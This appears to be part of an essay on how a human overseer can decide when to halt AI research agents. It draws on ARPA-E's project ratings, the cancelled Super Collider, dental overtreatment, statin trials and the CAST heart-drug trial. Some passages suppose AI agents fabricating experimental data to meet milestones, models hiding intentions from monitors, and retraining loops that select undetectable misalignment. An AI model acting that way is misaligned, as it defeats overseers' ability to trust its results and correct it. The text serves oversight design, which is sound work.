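The overseer shouldn't settle disagreements among AI systems by majority vote. In a test of 15 models on Colombian law, at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. The majority therefore overruled a model that had the right answer on about one question in seven, and the overseer can't tell from the votes which questions those are.

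A better approach is to ask the reviewer that flagged the work for one specific claim that somebody could check, because a reviewer that has found a real fault can usually point to it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that AI systems work together to reduce a disagreement to the specific point it depends on, and argues that this suits a weak judge better than debate does. If the objection is that 30 of the experiment's 100 test cases also appeared in the monitor's training data, the overseer can check it by having a computer compare the two lists, without needing to understand how the monitor works.

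Some objections will need a specialist. Splits are a good use of her time because she starts with a particular question instead of a whole paper, but she should not spend all her time on them. In the example with *r* = 0.6, about 13% of faults produce a split, and nearly 14% get past both reviewers. The only way to find the second group is to spot-check a random sample of the results that both reviewers passed.

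With the invented numbers above, a split raises the probability of a fault from 5% to 8.6%. That justifies holding back the one result until someone settles the split, but not halting the program. As with a monitor's alarms, a sudden rise in the number of splits is more serious. If 200 results a week normally produce about 15 splits and one week produces 30, chance is very unlikely to explain the increase. If the reviewers and their instructions have not changed, the research probably has, and the overseer should stop the part of the program where the splits are concentrated until she knows why.

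When nobody can settle the disagreement and the result supports releasing a model, the overseer should treat the result as having failed and ask for a different kind of evidence, because a wrong approval usually does more harm than a wrong rejection. Elasky and colleagues make the same point about training, where rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward, but approving a bad one teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

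## How funders cancel research they cannot judge

An overseer who sets goals and approves results, but no longer reads the research in between, resembles a funding body. Funders also have to decide when to stop other people's work, and some understand that work far better than others. At ARPA-E, an American agency for energy research, managers with doctorates in science or engineering judge each project every three months. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator that most members of Congress probably could not have described.

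### Red, yellow and green at ARPA-E

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) funds risky technologies that companies are unlikely to develop alone. The average award is $2.3 million, and most projects last two to three years. Before work begins, the research team and an ARPA-E program director agree on technical targets with dates, called milestones. For example, a battery might have to keep 80% of its capacity after 500 charges by the end of the first year.

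Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney analyzed the agency's internal records, and the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), a review by the body that advises the US government on science, draws on their work. Each quarter a team reports its progress and meets its program director, who rates the project on technical results, cost, schedule and overall status. ARPA-E's *GOPHURRS Technical Project Management Aspects* (2024), a briefing for new grantees, defines the overall ratings:

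- Green means that the project is on track.
- Yellow means that it is behind schedule but looks recoverable.
- Red means that it is unlikely to meet its final targets, or is so late that recovery is difficult or unlikely.

Teams rate their own milestones first. The agency asks them to show the data instead of just saying that they met a target, and it sometimes rates the milestones differently.

Over all the quarters in the data, program directors rated projects green 55% of the time, yellow 38% and red 7%. Here is how the ratings changed from one quarter to the next:

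| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

The agency ended 25 of 440 projects early, or about 6%. The National Academies count only 234 projects completed by the end of 2015, so the share among completed projects may be nearer 11%. All but three of the 25 were rated red when they ended, and the most common reason for stopping was missed milestones. But 39% of projects had at least one red quarter, so most projects that got into serious trouble continued.

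Program directors were much more likely to change a project than to end it. On average they added $0.2 million to its budget and half a year to its length. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted. The share with any milestone change is probably higher, because the database did not flag changes to an existing milestone's target or date. In *Know when to fold ‘em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) describe the staff's options as abandoning a project or shrinking or extending its budget or timeline. They found that staff changed timelines especially often, and more in response to poor performance than to strong performance.

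Changing the program director did not seem to harm projects. About 70% of projects had at least one such change. After controlling for organization type, award size and planned length, Goldstein and Kearney found no significant link between these changes and early termination or the final rating. Projects whose program director changed were more likely to file a patent application.

The ratings clearly predict which projects ARPA-E stops, but this does not show that they measure quality, because the program director who rates a project also recommends whether to end it. Project outputs are somewhat better evidence. Goldstein and Kearney found that projects with a shortened timeline or a reduced budget were less likely to yield short-term research outputs than projects that ended up at a similar size. Staff may have correctly identified the weak projects, but the cuts may also have disrupted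 the work, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

### What a milestone measures

Technical milestones partly measure the quality of applied research, because a battery that fails after 100 charges is a worse battery whatever it cost. But a missed target doesn't always mean the work was poor, so the program director tries to find out why the team missed it. If the target was too ambitious, the director may lower it, change its date or drop it. If the team met the target easily, the director may make later ones harder.

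An overseer who cannot follow the research can compare a measured number with a target, but she would need help to set the target. If the research misses it, she cannot tell whether the target was too ambitious or the approach is failing. The National Academies studied the careers of 32 program directors, all of whom held research doctorates.

Adjustable milestones also make the ratings harder for outsiders to interpret. A project can return to green because the work improved or because someone made the milestones easier. Goldstein and Kearney found that milestone changes were correlated with ratings, but they could not infer causation from the data because the agency does not systematically record why it changes a milestone.

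The National Academies defend this discretion. A rule that ended every project after two red quarters in a row might stop one whose lead scientist had been ill for a few months, and some projects with consecutive red quarters did recover and run to full term. The table of ratings gives a rough estimate of how many improving projects such a rule would stop. Of 100 red projects, 66 would be red again the next quarter, and the rule would stop them all. If the chance of improving stayed the same, about 22 of those 66 would have improved by the following quarter, though mostly only to yellow. The estimate of 22 is probably too high for red projects in general, because the table leaves out projects that the agency ended before their next rating.

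### The Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider, an 87-kilometer ring planned near Dallas, would have been the world's largest particle accelerator. Physicists would have used it to smash protons together and study what matter is made of. The Department of Energy was paying for most of it, so Congress had to approve the money every year.

The Department of Energy's cost estimate for the Superconducting Super Collider grew from $5.3 billion in 1987 to $8.25 billion in 1991, according to *Super Collider* (1993) by GAO, the office that audits federal spending for Congress. In June 1993 GAO warned in *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion* that nobody could reliably estimate the total. The American Physical Society's retrospective, *Congress Cancels Funding for the SSC*, reports that the department's own review that year arrived at $11.5 billion.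 According to *Looking Back* (1993), which the American Institute of Physics published a week after the cancellation, a senior department official had promised in 1989 to build the collider for $5.9 billion or not at all. By 1991 the estimate was 40% above that limit, but construction went ahead.

The management reviews damaged the collider as much as its price did. In February 1993, GAO's *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule* reported that the main contractor still had no fully working system for tracking cost and schedule. Design and ordinary construction were on course to exceed their $1.25 billion budget by $630 million. By June, GAO had also reported that the contractor and the department had been slow to tell Congress about expected cost increases. At a hearing that month, Representative John Dingell called the collider one of the worst cases of contract mismanagement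 that his colleagues had seen.

The House voted 280 to 150 on June 24 to stop building the Superconducting Super Collider and spend the remaining money on shutting it down, according to AIP's *House Roll Call Vote on Cancellation of Superconducting Super Collider* (1993). Negotiators from the two chambers then kept the collider's critics out of their meeting and restored the full funding. On October 19 the House rejected this, and the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the negotiators would give way. The Los Angeles Times' *Measure to Kill Super Collider Goes to Clinton* reported that the Senate passed the final bill 89 to 11, and that $640 million meant for construction would go to closing out contracts instead. The vote covered a whole energy spending bill, so it overstates Senate opposition to the collider. The country had already spent more than $2 billion on the project.

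The quality of the physics played little part in the decision. Sherwood Boehlert, who helped lead the House campaign against the collider, called it "good science" that was "not affordable". AIP heard few arguments over the years that the science was flawed, although the Cato Institute, a think tank that wanted Congress to kill the project, claimed that doubts about its scientific merit were growing. One member of the House energy subcommittee told a department witness that "no one can challenge you, because we don't know a damn thing". Senator Malcolm Wallop, a supporter, thought members could understand little of the program except small sums spent on scandalous things.

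Cost overruns alone do not explain why Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider. AIP's *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993) reports that the House spared the space station by a single vote the same week it voted against the collider. By AIP's account, the station had many of the same problems but supported far more jobs in more parts of the country. The Los Angeles Times' *A Costly Monument to ‘Big Science’ Difficulties* (1993) reports that local politicians had read the collider's 712-page technical proposal for its promise of 15,000 jobs.

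| Funder | Signal | What it tracked |
|---|---|---|
| ARPA-E | Results against technical milestones | Quality, in part |
| ARPA-E | Why a team missed a milestone | Quality, if the program director understands the field |
| ARPA-E | Cost and schedule ratings | Cost and punctuality |
| Congress | Rising estimates | Cost |
| Congress | No working system for tracking costs, late disclosure | Management |
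| Congress | Plans to shrink or drop components | What the machine could discover |
| Congress | Jobs, the deficit, few foreign contributions | Politics and the budget |

The plans to shrink the machine were the only signal on Congress's list that concerned the science. The department intended to eliminate, reduce or defer components to keep to its budget. GAO warned that this would limit the experiments physicists could do, which an auditor could see without judging the physics.

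Congress had to decide whether the collider was worth $11 billion, and it could accept the physicists' word on the science and still refuse to pay. Opponents also argued that the collider was crowding out other research, particularly in medicine. A legislature can weigh cost and competing priorities without following any of the work, but it learns almost nothing from them about whether the results would have been sound, which an overseer of AI research most needs to know.

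### A stopped project yields no results

A bad project's failure eventually shows if the funder lets it run, but nobody sees what a good project would have found once the funder stops it. ARPA-E's records would look the same whether all of the 25 terminated projects would have succeeded or none would have.

The small number of terminations does limit the possible loss. Suppose that 40% of the other 415 projects, or 166, succeeded. Even if all 25 terminated projects would have succeeded, the agency would have lost 13% of 191 possible successes. A funder that stops half its projects could lose a much larger share. The agency may also not know for years whether it was right to continue the others, since few energy technologies could go from concept to market within a three-year award.

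Sometimes another group does similar work and gives a partial answer. In 2012 physicists at CERN, the European laboratory, found the Higgs boson, which the Super Collider would also have looked for. Their machine reaches about a third of the energy planned for the one in Texas. The cancellation delayed that discovery but did not prevent it. Nobody knows what physicists would have found at the higher energy, or what the country would have gained from spending the $11 billion on something else.

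A funder could run an experiment to estimate how many of its cancellations are mistakes. Buck (2022), in *Advice for New Scientific Funders (ARPA-H, ARIA, NSF TIP, etc.)*, urges new agencies to deliberately vary their methods, because otherwise they will not learn whether anything they do works. Applied to cancellation, this would mean randomly choosing some of the projects the funder had decided to cancel and letting them continue. If 4 out of 10 of these projects succeeded, the best estimate would be that 40% of cancellations were wrong, though with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. An overseer should not try this with an AI program that might do serious damage, but she could let a few randomly chosen halted projects continue on isolated machines.

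A funder also faces few consequences for cancelling research for bad reasons, because wrongful cancellations go unnoticed. The Federation of American Scientists' *When Ambition Meets Reality* describes how Department of Energy staff, mainly out of caution and habit, kept a clause in clean-energy awards that let the government end them for its own convenience. The clause later gave an administration an easy way to cancel projects it didn't want.

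AI companies, by contrast, probably have an incentive to let research continue. A halt visibly delays releases, but if it prevents a disaster, nobody sees the disaster and the halt may look needless.

### Funding AI agents

An overseer can write milestones for research that she could not do herself. She could require the sabotage monitor in the earlier examples to catch 90% of 200 sabotage attempts, devised by people who had no contact with the agents, while flagging fewer than 1% of harmless actions. Someone who knows the field would have to say whether 90% is a sensible target. But once the overseer has a target and an independent test, she can read the result as easily as a program director can read a battery's capacity.

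Much safety research has no such test. If a milestone requires only a finished experiment, an agent that invents the data will meet it on time and under budget. Finishing on time could then be a bad sign. Suppose 30% of sound experiments run late because something needs repeating, but only 10% of fabricated ones do. A late result would be evidence of sound work, but an overseer who copied Congress and watched cost and schedule would treat it as a warning.

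The program director's most useful question, why a team missed its target, is the hardest one for an overseer of AI research to use, because agents can always supply a fluent reason that she can't judge. She can ask a specialist to judge the reason, or she can adopt a fixed rule, such as halting after two red ratings, and accept that it will sometimes stop work that was about to recover. Such a mistake does much less harm when the work is halted than when it is cancelled. If a halted project resumes unchanged and the work proves sound, she knows the halt was needless. Over many halts she can estimate how often her rule is wrong, which Congress could not do after it closed the site in Texas.

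Human grantees are also slow. The Department of Energy (2026) asks applicants to plan a decision on whether to continue roughly every 12 to 18 months, while Anthropic released at least six models between April and September 2026. A five-person research team puts in about 325 workdays between two of ARPA-E's quarterly reviews. A hundred agents on one project would log as many days of work in a little over three days, and all 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform would do so in about 16 minutes. An agent's day may be worth more or less than a person's, but reviews on a human calendar will come too late. The overseer could instead order a review after a set amount of computing.

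A slow project gives a funder time to consult people outside it. ARPA-E typically gets three outside reviews of each full application, although its program directors often overrule them. About half of the projects it chose would not have been funded if it had picked those with the highest scores. In a later paper, Goldstein and Kearney report that program directors tend to fund proposals that experts disagree about, without a significant loss in short-term performance. Disagreement over whether an idea is promising is therefore a poor reason to stop a project. Disagreement over whether a finished experiment contains a fault is different, because at least one reviewer is wrong.

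Overseers of AI companies have fewer outsiders to ask, because the companies' methods are secret and, as METR found, the companies can redact the evidence. The auditors in the Super Collider case offer a more practical model. GAO could not have judged the physics, but Congress could send it to examine the accounts, and it found that the contractor could not track its own costs. An auditor at an AI company could ask for a list of the results that a release depends on and the raw data behind each. If the company could not produce them, the overseer would have a reason to halt the release without having to judge the research.

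Audits of this kind require staff. GAO reported in 2026 that one Department of Energy office was unlikely to be able to review its projects in depth at key decision points. Another office had agreed to help with independent assessments, but it had lost about 60% of its staff the year before.

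## How patients stop treatments they cannot assess

Congress could cancel the collider without understanding the physics, and its members lost little personally if they were wrong. A patient who stops a treatment bears the consequences himself, and he usually knows less medicine than the doctor who prescribed it. But he knows how he feels and can ask a second doctor.

### Services that buyers cannot judge

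A buyer can see a coat's color before paying for it and learn how a meal tastes by eating it, but some qualities are hard to judge even afterward. Darby and Karni (1973) drew attention to these qualities in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, and economists now call services that have them credence goods. A driver whose car runs again knows the repair was enough, but not whether the mechanic also replaced parts that still worked.

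Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, trace fraud by sellers to two conditions. The seller knows what the customer needs and the customer doesn't, and it is cheaper for one person to diagnose the problem and fix it. So the person who says how much work is necessary is also paid to do it. Darby and Karni argued that sellers in such markets would persistently prescribe too much even when they had to compete. Chiu and Karni reach a similar result in a formal model where two sellers charge the same price and customers can get a second opinion from the other seller at some cost. The model has no equilibrium without fraud. They also cite a finding that people in the Swiss canton of Ticino had about a third more operations than doctors and their relatives. Doctors and their relatives may simply be healthier, but they may also know when to refuse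 an operation.

An AI company combines diagnosis and service in the same way, since the staff and agents who say how much safety testing a model needs also build the model and run the tests. The overseer is in one respect worse off than the driver, because she often can't tell whether the testing was sufficient, while he can at least tell whether the car runs. A company in a hurry gains from doing too little testing rather than too much.

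### One patient and 180 dentists

Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, measured overtreatment directly by sending one man, with the same X-ray, to 180 randomly chosen Swiss dentists. He had slight decay confined to the enamel of one tooth. Drilling it was against Swiss guidelines and the judgment of four dentists who advised the researchers.

Fifty of the 180 dentists (28%) recommended at least one filling. They each proposed one to six fillings, at an average cost of 535 Swiss francs (about $550), and together they named at least 13 different teeth. Dentists with free time were more likely to recommend a filling, and each extra day's wait for an appointment lowered the likelihood by more than a percentage point. The number of dentists in the area made no clear difference.

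The man told some of the dentists that he had also sent his X-ray to an internet service for a diagnosis. This did not significantly change how often they recommended a filling, so the prospect of a check did not reliably deter unneeded treatment. The experiment can't show whether the unneeded recommendations came from greed or honest error, and it covers one patient with one harmless condition. The researchers could not ethically test for undertreatment, because they would have had to send out someone who needed treatment and might not get it.

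A second opinion would have helped this patient a good deal. Two of the 180 dentists picked at random would both have recommended a filling only about 8% of the time. They would have disagreed about 40% of the time, which would at least have warned him. Even without knowing any dentistry, he could also have checked whether they named the same teeth. Similarly, when two reviewers both say that an experiment is faulty, an overseer can ask each of them where the fault is. If they point to different places, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

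### Twelve bottles of tablets

A patient who feels worse after taking a tablet has his own evidence about it. Statins, which lower cholesterol and so prevent heart attacks, are a good test of how reliable that evidence is, because most people who start taking them stop, most often because of side effects.

*Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) reports on SAMSON, a trial of 60 people who had abandoned statins because of intolerable symptoms, most often muscle ache, and did not intend to try again. Each received twelve bottles, one for each month of a year. Four contained a statin, four contained identical tablets with no drug in them (a placebo) and four were empty. A computer program set the order at random, and neither the participants nor the staff who dealt with them knew which tablets were which. Participants rated their symptoms daily on a phone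 app, from 0 for none to 100 for the worst imaginable. Forty-nine completed the year.

| Month | Average symptom score | Months that participants cut short |
|---|---|---|
| No tablets | 8.0 | – |
| Placebo | 15.4 | 38 of 221 (17%) |
| Statin | 16.3 | 46 of 213 (22%) |

The participants had been right that the tablets made them feel worse, but nearly all of the effect also came from tablets with no drug in them. The researchers express this as

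nocebo ratio = (placebo score − no-tablet score) / (statin score − no-tablet score),

which is 7.4 / 8.3, or about 0.9. The nocebo effect is the harm that people feel because they expect a treatment to harm them.

Participants could not tell from how they felt whether they were taking a statin or a placebo. They abandoned 84 months of tablets because the symptoms were intolerable, and 46 of those were statin months. Someone who blamed the statin every time would have been right 55% of the time, hardly better than chance. Feeling better after stopping was no more informative. Within three days of stopping, symptoms fell by more than half in 50% of statin cases and 60% of placebo cases.

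The researchers had planned to calculate the ratio for each person and average the results. This failed because some people felt no worse on statins than on nothing, which made the denominator close to zero or negative. The planned method gave 2.2, with a 95% confidence interval from −62 to 67. Changing the main measure after results have begun to arrive is normally suspicious, but the researchers published both versions, and the comparison of average scores doesn't depend on the ratio. More importantly, SAMSON included only people whose symptoms had started within two weeks of starting a statin, so it shows little about slower side effects. It also can't rule out that statins harmed a few of the participants.

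Six months after the trial, once staff had discussed each person's results with them, 30 of the 60 were taking statins again and 18 still refused because of side effects. Ten of the 30 had found at least one month's tablets intolerable during the trial. SAMSON had no comparison group for restarting, so a few of the 30 might have restarted anyway.

In SAMSON, the months with empty bottles mattered as much as the months on placebo. *Why Do I Get Side Effects?* compares SAMSON with StatinWISE, a larger trial of 200 people that alternated statins and placebo but had no months without tablets. StatinWISE also found almost equal symptoms in the statin and placebo periods, but it couldn't separate symptoms caused by taking a tablet from aches people would have had anyway.

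### Why stopping and restarting misleads

Doctors commonly advise patients who suspect their tablets are making them feel ill to stop taking them and see whether they feel better. Howard and colleagues explain why this tends to confirm the suspicion even when it is wrong. People stop when they feel worst, so they will probably improve whether or not they stop, and they restart when they feel well, when they can only stay the same or get worse.

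Like a patient who stops a treatment when symptoms are at their worst, an overseer who halts work when the warning signs are at their worst has trouble telling whether stopping helped. Suppose a monitor raises about 30 alarms in a typical week and occasionally 45 by chance. If she halts part of the program after each bad week, the count will usually drop back to about 30 whether or not the halt did anything. She could find out by tossing a coin after each moderately bad week, halting only on heads, and comparing the counts that follow, provided the alarms are minor enough to risk letting the work continue.

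She could also copy SAMSON more directly. Suppose staff complain that a new model keeps introducing errors into their experiments. For twelve weeks, a computer could give each team, in random order, the new model, the old model under the new one's name, or no AI help. Staff would log the errors they noticed each day. If they logged as many errors with the renamed old model as with the new one, they would be reacting to the name. The weeks without AI would show how many errors occur anyway. Staff might recognize a model by its style, though, a problem SAMSON avoided by using identical tablets.

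### What needless stopping costs

In the earlier example, a false alarm was a twentieth as bad as a miss. Stopping a treatment that protects the patient can be much worse than that. Nielsen and Nordestgaard (2015), in *Negative statin-related news stories decrease statin persistence*, followed all 674,900 people in Denmark who started statins at age 40 or over between 1995 and 2010 and met a few conditions. About 14% of them stopped early, meaning they did not collect a second prescription within six months. Nielsen read 1,931 Danish news stories about statins and graded 110 as negative, 731 as positive and the rest as neutral.

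People exposed to more negative news had 9% higher odds of stopping early. If 14% would have stopped early otherwise, that raises the share to about 15%. After ten years, 9.9% of those who stopped early had had a heart attack, compared with 8.0% of similar people who continued. Over the whole study, the rate of heart attacks was 26% higher among those who stopped early.

The link between negative news, stopping statins and heart attacks is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. Nielsen and Nordestgaard estimate that negative news raised the risk of a heart attack by only about 2% through early stopping. People who keep taking their tablets may also look after themselves better in other ways. Early stoppers were slightly more likely to die in traffic accidents too, which statins can't explain, although that difference could be due to chance. Negative stories about statins were even more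 strongly associated with stopping blood pressure drugs than with stopping statins, so either the stories put people off tablets in general or something else was changing at the same time. Statisticians writing for the Science Media Centre (2015) pointed out that positive stories were about as strongly associated with staying on statins and were far more numerous, so the news as a whole may have kept more people on statins than it drove away.

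British evidence on the first link is somewhat stronger because it comes from a sudden change. In October 2013, two controversial articles about statins set off months of debate in the press. *Impact of statin related media coverage on use of statins* reports that existing users then temporarily became 11–12% more likely to stop, and estimates that more than 200,000 people across the UK stopped within six months. According to *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels*, this could have led to roughly 2,000 to 6,000 avoidable heart attacks, strokes and similar events, depending on how many resumed.

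An overseer faces a similar risk when the work she halts is a safeguard. If she stops a team that is improving a monitor because one of the team's experiments looks suspicious, the agents keep working under the old monitor. She can avoid this by halting the agents too, or by letting the safeguard work continue while staff investigate.

### Drugs that corrected a heartbeat

Statins did not cause most of the harm that patients taking them felt. In the 1980s, heart patients felt nothing unusual while taking drugs that were killing some of them.

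After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Studies had linked an increase in these beats to a fourfold higher death rate. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats very effectively, and American regulators had approved the first two for serious cases. Doctors prescribed them because they believed fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths, although earlier trials of drugs for irregular heartbeats had not shown this. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency, set up the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test that belief.

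DeMets and Friedman's *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* describes how the trial worked. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient. Only patients whose extra heartbeats fell by at least 80% entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to continue the drug or take a placebo. So the drug had worked for everyone in the main trial, judging by the one sign doctors could see.

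By the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The trial's final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), found no difference in non-fatal problems such as fainting, heart failure, chest pain or further heart attacks, so patients on the drugs had no warning symptom to notice.

His doctor could not have noticed much either. Among 20 such patients followed for about ten months, the chance that at least one would die or have a cardiac arrest was 82% on the drugs and 51% on placebo. A doctor with 20 patients was therefore only about 1.6 times as likely to see a death or cardiac arrest if they took the drugs. Because these patients were already at risk, a doctor who lost one had little reason to blame the drug.

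Suppressing the extra beats was a surrogate outcome, something researchers measure because it is quicker or easier to observe than the outcome they care about. Extra beats predicted death, but removing them with these drugs did not prevent it. An AI company would make the same mistake if it trained a model until a warning sign disappeared and concluded that the misbehavior had stopped.

### The board that stopped the trial

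CAST had a data and safety monitoring board, an independent committee that sees a trial's results while it is still running and can recommend stopping it. The board first met in March 1987, before the first patient enrolled. The investigators had planned to test only whether the drugs helped, since almost everyone expected them to. The board asked for stronger evidence of benefit than planned and added a boundary for harm, a level of excess deaths at which it would consider stopping the trial. It treated this boundary as advice because it also wanted to use its own judgment.

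To stay objective, the board reviewed tables that labeled the two groups "Drug X" and "Drug Y", though it could ask for the real names at any time. The table in this report lists the sudden deaths the board saw in the data and what the board did. The April 1989 figures are for encainide and flecainide only, and the 1991 figures cover the first two weeks of taking moricizine.

| Date | Sudden deaths, drug | Sudden deaths, placebo | Decision |
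|---|---|---|---|
| September 1988 | 19 | 3 | Continue, and keep the labels |
| April 1989 | 33 | 9 | Stop encainide and flecainide |
| April 1991 | 12 | 3 | Continue moricizine, meet again in three months |
| July 1991 | 15 | 3 | Stop moricizine |

When the board first decided to continue the trial, its data were incomplete because the clinics were slow to report deaths. The reported deaths were split 19 to 3. If the drugs made no difference and each death was equally likely to fall in either group, a split at least that uneven would happen only about once in 1,200 trials. Staff later added the deaths that had already occurred by then, and the split became 22 to 10. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 20 trials. DeMets and Friedman write that the board would have been in a very awkward position if it had stopped the trial and the evidence had then weakened. Testing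 the data repeatedly also makes a false result more likely. If chance alone would trigger each test 5% of the time, a board that tests five times at evenly spaced points will see at least one false result about 14% of the time.

In January 1989 the center that collected the data saw the gap widening in its monthly summaries and warned the government agency. The board learned which group was which on a conference call on March 2. It asked staff to verify the treatment codes and search every clinic for unreported deaths, then met in person on April 16 and 17. The new data confirmed the result, and the harm boundary had been crossed. The board notified the agency on the day it made its recommendation. The agency told the investigators the next day, and then drug regulators in the three countries involved. The public heard soon afterward, because many people outside the trial were taking the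 same drugs.

The board needed a count of deaths, a list of which patients were in which group, and confidence that the groups were otherwise alike, which random assignment provided. It did not need to know why the drugs killed people. Two years later, the final report still described the mechanism as unknown.

Medical knowledge did matter when the board decided how much to halt. The board let the moricizine part of the trial continue because few patients had taken the drug, its early results were slightly favorable, and it differed pharmacologically from the other two drugs. It also recommended a new design. In the first trial, every patient had taken an active drug during the trial-out period, so nobody could tell whether the deaths in those weeks were unusual. In the second, half of the new patients took a placebo for those two weeks, and more patients died on moricizine than on placebo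 during that time. By July 1991, the chance that the main part of the trial would show any benefit had also fallen below 10%.

### How far the verdict reached

Nobody knew why the drugs were dangerous, so nobody could say exactly which patients were at risk. *Preliminary report* (1989), the first published results, advised against encainide and flecainide for patients like those in the trial and said that the effect on others was unknown. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that later guidelines extended the warning to a related drug and to other kinds of heart disease without relevant data. An overseer who halts a program based on outcomes alone may have the same difficulty. She can tell that the agents in one group did worse, but without knowing why, she has to guess which other agents to stop.

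Philosophers of medicine often cite CAST as proof that doctors should trust outcome statistics over reasoning about mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes a dispute about this. Holman sees the case as massive sponsorship bias, given the drug industry's financial interests, and concludes that it doesn't settle which kind of evidence is better. On either reading, an overseer should want an independent body to count the outcomes, because a company's explanation of why its model is safe also comes from people with money at stake.

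### What an overseer could borrow

A comparison group is easier to arrange in AI research than in medicine. A company can run identical copies of an agent on the same tasks and change only one thing, whereas CAST had to rely on chance to make its groups alike. To test whether a new monitor prevents unauthorized actions, staff can give it to a random half of the agents and count confirmed cases in both halves. They should not count the monitor's own alarms, because a monitor that misses more would then look better.

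Serious incidents are rare, however. To have a 90% chance of detecting that one group has twice as many as the other, an overseer needs about 90 incidents in total, roughly the number of deaths and cardiac arrests in CAST. If one run in a million ends in a serious incident in the group with fewer, that takes about 30 million runs in each group. She could count less serious violations instead, but those are a surrogate, and a change that reduces them may not reduce the serious ones.

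A monitoring board would also need access that AI companies rarely give outsiders. The CAST board could see all the data and learn which group was which whenever it wanted, and the center that collected the data summarized it every month without being asked. A board at an AI company would need to see as much, even if it published none of it, and the company would have to agree in advance to act on the board's advice.

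The harder problem is measuring the outcome. Everyone agrees on what a death is, and in CAST enough people died within two years to settle the question. Much safety research has no clear standard of correctness, and the overseer has to decide before the outcome it is supposed to prevent, such as a released model causing a disaster, has happened. She has only surrogates, such as test results and the model's behavior in simulations. She can check how well each surrogate has predicted real incidents with earlier models, but that record may mislead her, because the extra heartbeats had also predicted deaths well before anyone tried to suppress them.

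Doctors often learn a treatment's outcome only after it is in use. Two of the three drugs were already on the market when CAST began, and the trial revealed the harm because each death affected only one patient, so the treated and untreated groups could still be compared. A company could release a model to a randomly chosen half of its customers and compare the two halves, which would work for harms that stay with the customer. It would not work for a model that attacks other companies' systems, because customers without the model would also be harmed, and severe enough harm would leave no later chance to stop.

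## Rules for halting that are set in advance

The board that stopped the heart-drug trial could compare the deaths with a boundary for harm it had set in advance. An overseer of AI research can also write down her triggers for halting before anything goes wrong, while nobody has a release date to defend. The main proposals differ in what happens when the evidence is missing or unclear. Some let research continue until a warning appears. Another stops work that the people responsible for it cannot explain. The strictest require somebody to show that a training run is safe before it may start or continue.

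Whether research continues or halts by default matters most when a safeguard fails without anyone noticing. If research continues by default, a broken monitor raises no alarms, so the overseer has no reason to act. If continuing requires a demonstration of safety that relies on the monitor, someone has to keep showing that the monitor works, and the run stops when they can't.

### Continue unless a warning appears

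In bowling, bumpers are barriers that keep a beginner's ball out of the gutters. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) borrows the name for a way of training AI systems about as capable as human experts. It concedes that nobody is likely to understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a particular attempt will succeed, so it relies on catching failures:

1. Developers train a model and fine-tune it to be helpful, harmless and honest.
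2. Several times along the way, they test it with many methods at once, such as inspecting its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behavior.
3. If a test gives a warning, they look for the approximate cause, which might be a badly designed reward.
4. They undo the fine-tuning as far as necessary, fix the cause and try again.
5. They repeat this until no warnings appear, or change plans if the attempts keep failing in the same way.
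6. After release they continue to monitor the model, and a serious warning sends them back to step 3.

Anthropic expects about half a dozen of these methods, each built to a high standard, to be enough together, though it does not trust any one of them alone. A model would have to evade all of them at once, which would mean hiding its intentions in both its written reasoning and its internal workings, and telling real opportunities for harm from staged ones.

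Repeating the loop creates a problem of its own. Suppose the tests catch 95% of misaligned models, never stop a sound one, and work equally well on every attempt:

| Attempts that produce a misaligned model | Average number of attempts until one passes | Chance that the model that passes is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 4.8% |
| 95% | 10.3 | 49% |

An overseer doesn't know which row of the table she is in, but the number of attempts is a clue. A model that passes on the tenth try deserves much less trust than one that passes on the first, even if their test results are identical. The real situation would be worse than the table suggests, because each repair favors models that the tests can't catch. Anthropic thinks developers with excellent versions of all the tests might run the loop thousands of times without much harm, but a handful of attempts could be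 too many for developers with only two or three tests. The essay sets no limit on attempts, so an overseer who adopts the plan should choose one beforehand.

People at the company decide whether to respond to a warning. Anthropic's standard is that a warning deserves a response if it convinces well-informed experts that the model's alignment is worse than they had expected, or that severe misalignment is more than a remote possibility. The essay adds that these judgments must take account of competitors and regulation, and that it is prudent to investigate more when others aren't already taking much greater risks. The company may therefore do less in response to a warning when a rival is reckless.

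The loop requires discarding training, possibly a great deal of it. The monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

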